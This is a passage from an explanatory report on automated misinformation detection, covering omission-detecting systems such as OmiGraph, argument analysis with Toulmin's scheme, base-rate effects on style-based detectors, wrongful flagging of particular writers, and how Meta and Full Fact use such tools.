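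Searching also costs far more than counting words. According to Singh and colleagues, the price can reach tens of dollars per 1,000 sources. If it were $20, the 22 sources that Grok-4.3 cited per claim would cost about 44 cents, or $4.40 for an article with ten claims. A platform could spend less by checking only some articles, but it would then need another way to choose them.

Some disagreements remain even when the evidence is available. Singh and colleagues examined claims whose labels didn't match an independent judgement and found that some depended on how a disputed issue was framed, such as the status of Kashmir. Reasonable judges can describe the same facts differently in such cases, and a verdict of true or false hides the disagreement.

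The benchmark also has no label for claims that mislead without being strictly false, which is a serious gap for a notice like the Eastmere council's. A program that checked each reported result would find evidence for all twelve clean samples and pass the notice. To detect the three samples the notice left out, it would have to compare the notice with another account of the tests.

### Comparing reports of the same event

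In December 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, presented OmiGraph, a detector that makes such comparisons. It works as follows:

1. It gathers news articles published in the three days before the item and keeps those closest to it in meaning.
2. It splits the item and the articles into sentences.
3. A language model compares sentences from the item with sentences from the articles. If the item seems to leave something out, the model suggests a motive, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions".
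4. A neural network combines the sentences with the suggested motives, and adds the result to the features of an ordinary detector.

Wang and colleagues added OmiGraph to nine existing detectors and tested them on posts in English and Chinese. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over real and fake items, for five of the nine.

| Detector | English: alone | English: with OmiGraph | Chinese: alone | Chinese: with OmiGraph |
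|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 71.1 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 84.1 |
| DualEmo (emotion features) | 71.9 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| RAV (retrieved evidence) | 71.9 | 74.3 | 79.3 | 83.5 |
| NEP (news from the same period) | 72.7 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 85.9 |
| Language model, prompted only | 55.6 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 83.4 |

The average gain over all nine was 5.4 points, or 4.2 without the prompted language model. That model raises the average because adding OmiGraph also gave it training on labelled examples, which it had lacked. NEP's gain, about 3 points in each language, is the best estimate of what the search for omissions adds, because NEP already compares each item with other news from the same period.

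Much of even this gain may come from the language model's general knowledge or its interpretation of the item, rather than from finding real omissions. Wang and colleagues also tested two versions for cases where no other reports exist, in which a language model makes up the missing context. With BERT on the English posts, the better version scored 74.2, compared with 75.3 with real reports and 71.1 for BERT alone, so almost three-quarters of the improvement remained without outside reports.

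The scores also don't show how many true but misleading items OmiGraph catches, because the labels record only whether an item is real or fake. In the study's main example, a post accuses Chicago officials of "protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph found a report that the city planned to sue the Trump administration over a threat to its funding, and gave obscuring the context of the city's policy as the writer's possible motive. The report is useful background, but the motive is a guess, and the post's wording is loaded enough that a style-based detector might flag it anyway.

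The comparison would work well on the council's notice if a local newspaper had already reported that the laboratory took fifteen samples. If the notice came first, there would be nothing to compare it with, and a correction published the next day would fall outside the three-day window. If every newspaper had copied the notice, their agreement would make the notice look complete.

Not every omission is a fault, since any report has to leave things out. When a language model sorted the omissions in 500 English and 500 Chinese items, misinformation more often lacked comparative figures and other people's views, while real news more often simplified complex issues. These differences are averages and depend on the model's own classification. The text alone may not show whether a writer cut a comparison to save space or to mislead.

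### Taking an argument apart

To decide whether an omission matters, a reader has to know what conclusion the text suggests and how the missing fact would affect it. Leitner and colleagues propose using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for this, which divides an argument into six parts. The table applies the scheme to the council's notice.

| Part | Role | In the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Eastmere's water is safe (implied) |
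| Data | The information offered for it | Twelve clean samples |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the data relevant | Clean published samples mean a clean supply (implied) |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | None; a statement that the council published every result would help |
| Qualifier | A limit on the strength or scope of the claim | None; "at these twelve taps" would be one |
| Rebuttal | A condition under which the claim fails | None; "unless other samples contained lead" would be one |

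The data are accurate, so checking them finds no errors. The weak point is the warrant, which holds only if the published samples represent the whole supply. *GroundWork* (2026), which uses the scheme to connect human and machine reasoning, notes that separating the parts makes a disagreement more specific. Here, a reader can accept all twelve results and still reject the warrant.

This analysis examines the step from true statements to a false conclusion, which style-based detectors and sentence-by-sentence fact-checks both miss. It needs a person or program that can work out the unstated parts of the argument, and then evidence to test them. For the notice, Toulmin's scheme leads to the useful question of how many samples the laboratory took, but answering it takes outside evidence.

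Language models are better at some parts of this work than others. In *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests published in April, the best model scored 0.91 at identifying an argument's warrant, but it had two possible warrants to choose from, which the council's notice does not provide. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 had to write the warrants itself. Two experts found 61.7 per cent of them acceptable, compared with 45.5 per cent of warrants written by people. GPT-4 is an old model, but the low figure for people suggests that the task is difficult.

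Finding the flaw in an argument is harder still. No model in *ArgBench* scored above 0.13 at detecting fallacies in a collection of US presidential debates, though the best reached 0.51 on another collection. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), even OpenAI's o3 had difficulty telling whether sentences in a scientist's reply accepted or disputed a reviewer's criticism. When searching for evidence, the models in that paper tended to give whichever answer was most common. Stronger models than o3 now exist, but a developer would still need to test them on news before relying on their analysis.

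Better models would not remove disputes about emphasis. The two reports on the blood-clot tablet use the same data but rely on different assumptions. The wording "doubled" relies on the assumption that a large relative increase is a reason to worry, while "one per 10,000" relies on the assumption that a rare harm is not. A program could state both assumptions clearly, but readers could still reasonably disagree about which to accept.

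## Deciding what a style score may be used for

A platform could use a style score to choose which articles to check against outside evidence. It could also use the score to label, demote or remove articles. Whether any of these uses is reasonable depends on how many flags are wrong and how much harm each wrong flag does.

### One detector at two base rates

Potthast and colleagues tested a hyperpartisanship detector on articles from 2016. It flagged 89 per cent of hyperpartisan articles but also 38 per cent of mainstream ones. The table applies these rates to two streams of 10,000 articles.

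| | 5% hyperpartisan | 50% hyperpartisan |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan articles flagged | 445 | 4,450 |
| Hyperpartisan articles missed | 55 | 550 |
| Mainstream articles flagged | 3,610 | 1,900 |
| Mainstream articles passed | 5,890 | 3,100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 70% |
| Share of unflagged articles that are hyperpartisan | 0.9% | 15% |

The published precision of 69 per cent depends on about half of the test articles being hyperpartisan. Where only one article in twenty is hyperpartisan, the same detector wrongly flags about eight articles for every one it flags correctly.

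A flag carries the same amount of information in both streams. It multiplies the odds that an article is hyperpartisan by

$$\frac{0.89}{0.38} \approx 2.3$$

At a base rate of 5 per cent the odds start at 1 to 19, so multiplying them by 2.3 raises them only to about 1 to 8. The detector would wrongly flag 3,610 of the 9,500 mainstream articles in that stream. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, that number would have to fall to about 49.

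### Style as a pre-screen

Potthast and colleagues proposed a more modest use, in which the detector would pick out hyperpartisan articles for a closer check and mainstream articles would skip it. They considered this safe because none of the mainstream articles in their corpus was mostly false and only 8 were mixtures of true and false.

That reasoning depends on the mix of articles. In the corpus, about 39 per cent of the partisan articles with factual claims contained misinformation, compared with about 1 per cent of the mainstream ones. The next table applies those shares to the stream with 5 per cent hyperpartisan articles. It assumes that, within each group, the detector flags true and false articles at the same rate.

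| | Articles with misinformation | Sent for checking | Never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan | 194 | 173 | 21 |
| Mainstream | 93 | 35 | 58 |
| Total | 287 | 208 | 79 |

Mainstream articles accounted for less than 3 per cent of the misinformation in the corpus, but they account for about a third of it here because there are so many more of them. They also make up most of what the filter misses. The figure of 93 is uncertain because it rests on 8 articles. Mixtures may also be less serious than outright fabrications. But the filter would pass a false report written in calm prose, and nobody downstream would find out.

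The filter does save some effort. If a team can check 200 articles a day, a random sample from the whole stream would include about 6 with misinformation, while a random sample from the flagged articles would include about 10. Starting with the highest scores would probably do better still. However, a team that already had a list of the partisan publishers would not need the filter, because 200 articles from those publishers would include about 78 with misinformation.

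A team that uses the filter should also check some unflagged articles. If it used 40 of its 200 daily checks on a random sample of them, it would find about 9 articles with misinformation a day instead of 10. After a month it would have checked 1,200 unflagged articles and could roughly estimate how much misinformation the filter misses. Reader reports and unusually fast spread can also lead the team to false articles written in a sober style.

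### What a wrong flag costs

Acting on a flag does more good than harm on average only if

$$p \times B > (1 - p) \times C$$

where *p* is the share of flags that are right, *B* is the benefit of acting on a right one and *C* is the cost of acting on a wrong one. In the stream above, 208 of the 4,055 flagged articles contain misinformation, so *p* is about 5 per cent. A wrong flag must then cost less than about a twentieth of what a right one gains. The table ranks five uses by that cost.

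| Use | Effect of a wrong flag | Can a weak style score support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring trends | Shifts an estimate, but affects no individual author | Yes, if the error rates stay constant |
| Ordering a queue for fact-checkers | Wastes some of a checker's time | Yes, if articles can also enter the queue in other ways |
| Adding a warning | Makes readers doubt an accurate article | Only if the warning is about style |
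| Lowering reach | Hides an accurate article from many readers | Only if the style itself is the problem |
| Removing a post | Silences an accurate author | No |

Measuring a trend requires a correction, because most flags in the stream are wrong. If *q* is the share of articles that the detector flags, the estimated share of hyperpartisan articles is

$$\frac{q - 0.38}{0.89 - 0.38}$$

When 5 per cent of articles are hyperpartisan, the detector flags 40.6 per cent of the stream, and the formula correctly gives 5 per cent. But if mainstream editors adopted a slightly livelier style and the false-alarm rate rose from 38 to 40 per cent, the formula would give 8.7 per cent, even though the share of hyperpartisan articles had not changed. Researchers who use a detector this way need to recheck a sample by hand regularly.

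A warning that an article may be false would be wrong about 19 times in 20. It would appear on four articles in ten, so readers would probably learn to ignore it. Even if half the articles were hyperpartisan, only about 28 per cent of the flagged articles would contain misinformation. A notice that a headline uses strongly emotional language is easier to defend, because that is what the program measured.

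Lowering reach may do more damage than a warning, because an author who doesn't know about it can't object. Removal is the most severe step, and Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* limits it to a few cases, such as false claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting. To apply those rules, a moderator has to know what a post claims and what it could lead to, which a style score doesn't measure.

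### Who gets flagged wrongly

Average error rates hide the fact that some honest writers use a flagged style much more often than others. Take this invented post by a parent in Eastmere:

> My son was crying and terrified. The police never came.

Two of its ten words are emotional and one is a certainty marker. The simple classifier that gave the sensational item about Eastmere's water a score of 0.75 would give this post

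$$z = -3 + 0.15 \times 20 + 0.15 \times 10 = 1.5, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

The post may be entirely accurate. A style score can also wrongly flag activists describing an abuse, reporters covering a massacre and tabloids with a well-sourced scandal. Even some large language models call true entertainment news fake.

*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022) lists four groups that such errors can harm: people looking for information, the sources of that information, its subjects, and those who supply evidence. If a platform hides the parent's post, the parent loses an audience and other residents miss a report about their police.

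Some of the clearest error rates for particular groups of writers come from tests of programs that detect machine-written text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven such detectors by Liang and colleagues. One labelled nearly 98 per cent of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written, while the detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a later audit by Jabarian and Imas on 1,992 excerpts from everyday genres, in which openly available detectors mistook up to 78 per cent of human text for machine text. When the auditors capped false alarms at 0.5 per cent, only one commercial detector still worked.

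Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that most studies compare different groups of writers, so differences in subject or personal habits may explain part of the gap. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that these detectors mainly penalise formal prose. In its tests, a detector flagged 46.5 per cent of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, at the default threshold. When thresholds were set so that detectors caught 90 per cent of machine-written text, they flagged none of the Hinglish texts but still wrongly flagged 8 per cent of formal essays by native speakers. The results are compatible if the bias against second-language writers depends largely on the threshold, but writers judged at the default setting would still face that bias.

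These rates don't carry over directly to misinformation detectors, which are more likely to penalise informal and emotional writing than formal prose. Moderation classifiers are a closer comparison for victims and activists. According to *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), several studies found that these classifiers often mistake African American English for hate speech, and that harmless mentions of words such as "gay" or "Muslim" raise the false-alarm rate. Someone reporting an attack on a mosque would find it hard to avoid such words.

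Honest writers who use AI are a large group too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 US newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram classified about 9 per cent of them as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher shares in small local papers and in subjects such as weather. The share may well have changed since.

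Among 10,000 newspaper articles, about 900 would contain AI-written text. Suppose all 900 were accurate and a platform used the misinformation detector that Su and colleagues tested on ChatGPT's paraphrases of true news. At the same error rates, it would wrongly flag 684 of them, compared with 171 if people had written them. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the articles are only partly AI-written and better training data removed most of the detector's bias. AI-written text is still a reason to check an article sooner, since the newspaper study found invented claims 8.2 times as often in articles flagged as AI-written, but it doesn't show that any particular article is false.

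### Facebook's clickbait filter

Facebook has used a style-based classifier on a very large scale, but to detect clickbait rather than misinformation. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) explain in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they exaggerated and whether they withheld information readers needed to understand what the article was about. The program then learned which phrases were common in clickbait headlines but not in others, much as a spam filter does. Business Insider's *Facebook is changing its News Feed to try to stomp out 'clickbait'* adds that each headline got a score, and that if a high share of a Page's links scored high, Facebook would place all of that Page's links lower in users' feeds.

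That penalty also affected a Page's posts that weren't clickbait. A year later, Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that Facebook would also judge individual posts and score withheld information and exaggeration separately. Neither announcement gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest headlines the filter demoted.

Facebook published its two criteria for clickbait and promised to lift the penalty from any Page that stopped posting it, because it wanted publishers to adapt. If a publisher replaces "You'll never believe who fell" with the person's name, readers get a better headline, even if the publisher only wants to avoid the penalty. Adaptation is much less helpful when style is used as a proxy for falsity. A publisher can remove the capitals and exclamation marks from a false story without changing the claim, which makes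 the story harder to detect and perhaps more convincing.

Publishers also look for ways around a rule. Fortune (2016) counted the change as Facebook's fourth or fifth against clickbait in two years. Press Gazette reported that when Facebook later published a fuller list of what it demotes, it kept the workings secret "for adversarial reasons". Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also keeps honest writers from learning why their posts reach so few people.

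A language model can now rewrite an article in a neutral tone in seconds, so evading style-based detection is easier than it was in 2017. Potthast and colleagues reasonably expected evasion to be difficult then, because authors presumably have little control over their style. But evasion could work well even before such tools were common. *SOK* describes a style-based detector whose accuracy fell from over 80 per cent on routine tasks to about 50 per cent when its developers tested it against deliberate evasion.

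### Advice to distrust capitals and strong words

Readers who follow such advice are applying a style-based detector by hand, and they make the same two errors. They may dismiss an accurate post by a frightened parent or trust a false report because it is calm.

Style cues can be unreliable because readers may react to the same cue in opposite ways. Peng, Meng and Issaka (2024), in *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, asked 29 people aged 51 to 76 to think aloud while reading health articles, four of which contained misinformation. One participant became suspicious on seeing the word "lying" in capitals, while another noticed the writer's plight because of the capitals and felt sympathy. Omissions were harder to notice. A man in his late fifties accepted that Covid-19 was "99.99% curable" without realising that the figure left out people over 50. A sample of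 29 is too small to show how often each reaction occurs.

Peng and colleagues note that earlier training focused on cues such as misspellings and awkward layouts, and recommend teaching people how persuasive arguments work. Simple cues can still prompt a reader to look something up, but it is dangerous to believe a text because it lacks words in all capitals.

### Misinformation systems in use

Facebook extended its phrase method to health in 2019, using common phrases to predict which posts exaggerated or sold supposed remedies and showing those posts lower in the feed, according to its *Addressing Sensational Health Claims* (2019). Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed the guideline on sensational health content in July 2025, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. The change log gives no reason, so the removal isn't evidence that the method failed. Meta kept its clickbait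 guideline, and its *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* lists clickbait among the content the company demotes.

For misinformation in general, the signals Meta describes have little to do with style. Outside the United States, its software looks for posts that users flag as false or respond to with disbelief, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. PolitiFact, a fact-checker in Meta's programme, also lists how fast a post spreads and keywords during major news events. Meta may show a suspected post lower in the feed until someone reviews it, so a wrong prediction can temporarily reduce an accurate post's reach.

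Independent fact-checkers then give the rating. Meta applies it to identical and near-identical copies, but generally not to similar claims, because a small difference in wording can change whether a claim is true. The fact-checkers can also choose the rating "Missing Context", which would suit the Eastmere council's notice. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, the company generally labels such posts without limiting their reach.

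This system is of little use unless people check what the pre-screen selects, and their role is shrinking. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States in favour of Community Notes like those on X. In September 2026 it was testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, and its oversight board urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

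Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs the clearest example of a pre-screen. On a typical weekday, its software processes about a third of a million sentences from newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliament. A fine-tuned BERT model sorts them by type of claim and discards those that nobody can check, such as predictions. Full Fact says this leaves tens of thousands. The software then scores how likely each remaining claim is to be worth a fact-checker's time, which is called its "checkworthiness".

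Style can play a small part in choosing what to fact-check. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model searches long videos for passages that make specific health claims, give advice or use emotive language. A person then watches the passages and decides what to check. Full Fact says of the model, "We never ask it 'Is this claim true?'" More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, which is good evidence that fact-checkers find them useful but doesn't show how many important claims the tools miss.

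*SOK* found that commercial checking services also combine software with human judgement. Vendors generally don't release their code or training data, so a buyer has to ask them for evidence or produce their own.

### Questions for a buyer or reviewer

1. What will happen to a flagged text, and what will a wrong flag cost? Write this down before looking at any accuracy figures.
2. What did the training labels describe? If they came from lists of publishers, the score measures resemblance to those publishers.
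3. How common is misinformation in the texts you will screen? Have people check a random sample, then calculate the share of flags that would be right at that base rate.
4. How well did the detector do on publishers, topics and periods that were absent from its training data? Ask for results at the threshold you will use.
5. Has anyone tested it on live texts? Fewer than 5 per cent of the methods in the 248 papers that *SOK* reviewed had such a test, and the few that did reported steep falls in performance.
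6. Does it find more misinformation than a list of known publishers or reports from users, for the same number of human checks?
7. How often does it flag accurate tabloid stories, victims' accounts, campaigners' posts, second-language writing and text edited with AI? With 200 accurate texts per group, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 7 points.
8. Does the score change when you change only a fact, such as 4 micrograms to 40? Does it stay the same when you change only the tone?
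9. Has the seller tested it on true statements that mislead? None of the papers in *SOK* specifically targeted insinuation or leading questions.
10. Who will check a random sample of the texts that it passes, and how often?
11. Can writers find out that the detector flagged them, and can a person reverse the decision?
12. What result would make you switch it off? Set the limit in advance, and repeat the measurements after any change to the detector or to the published rules.
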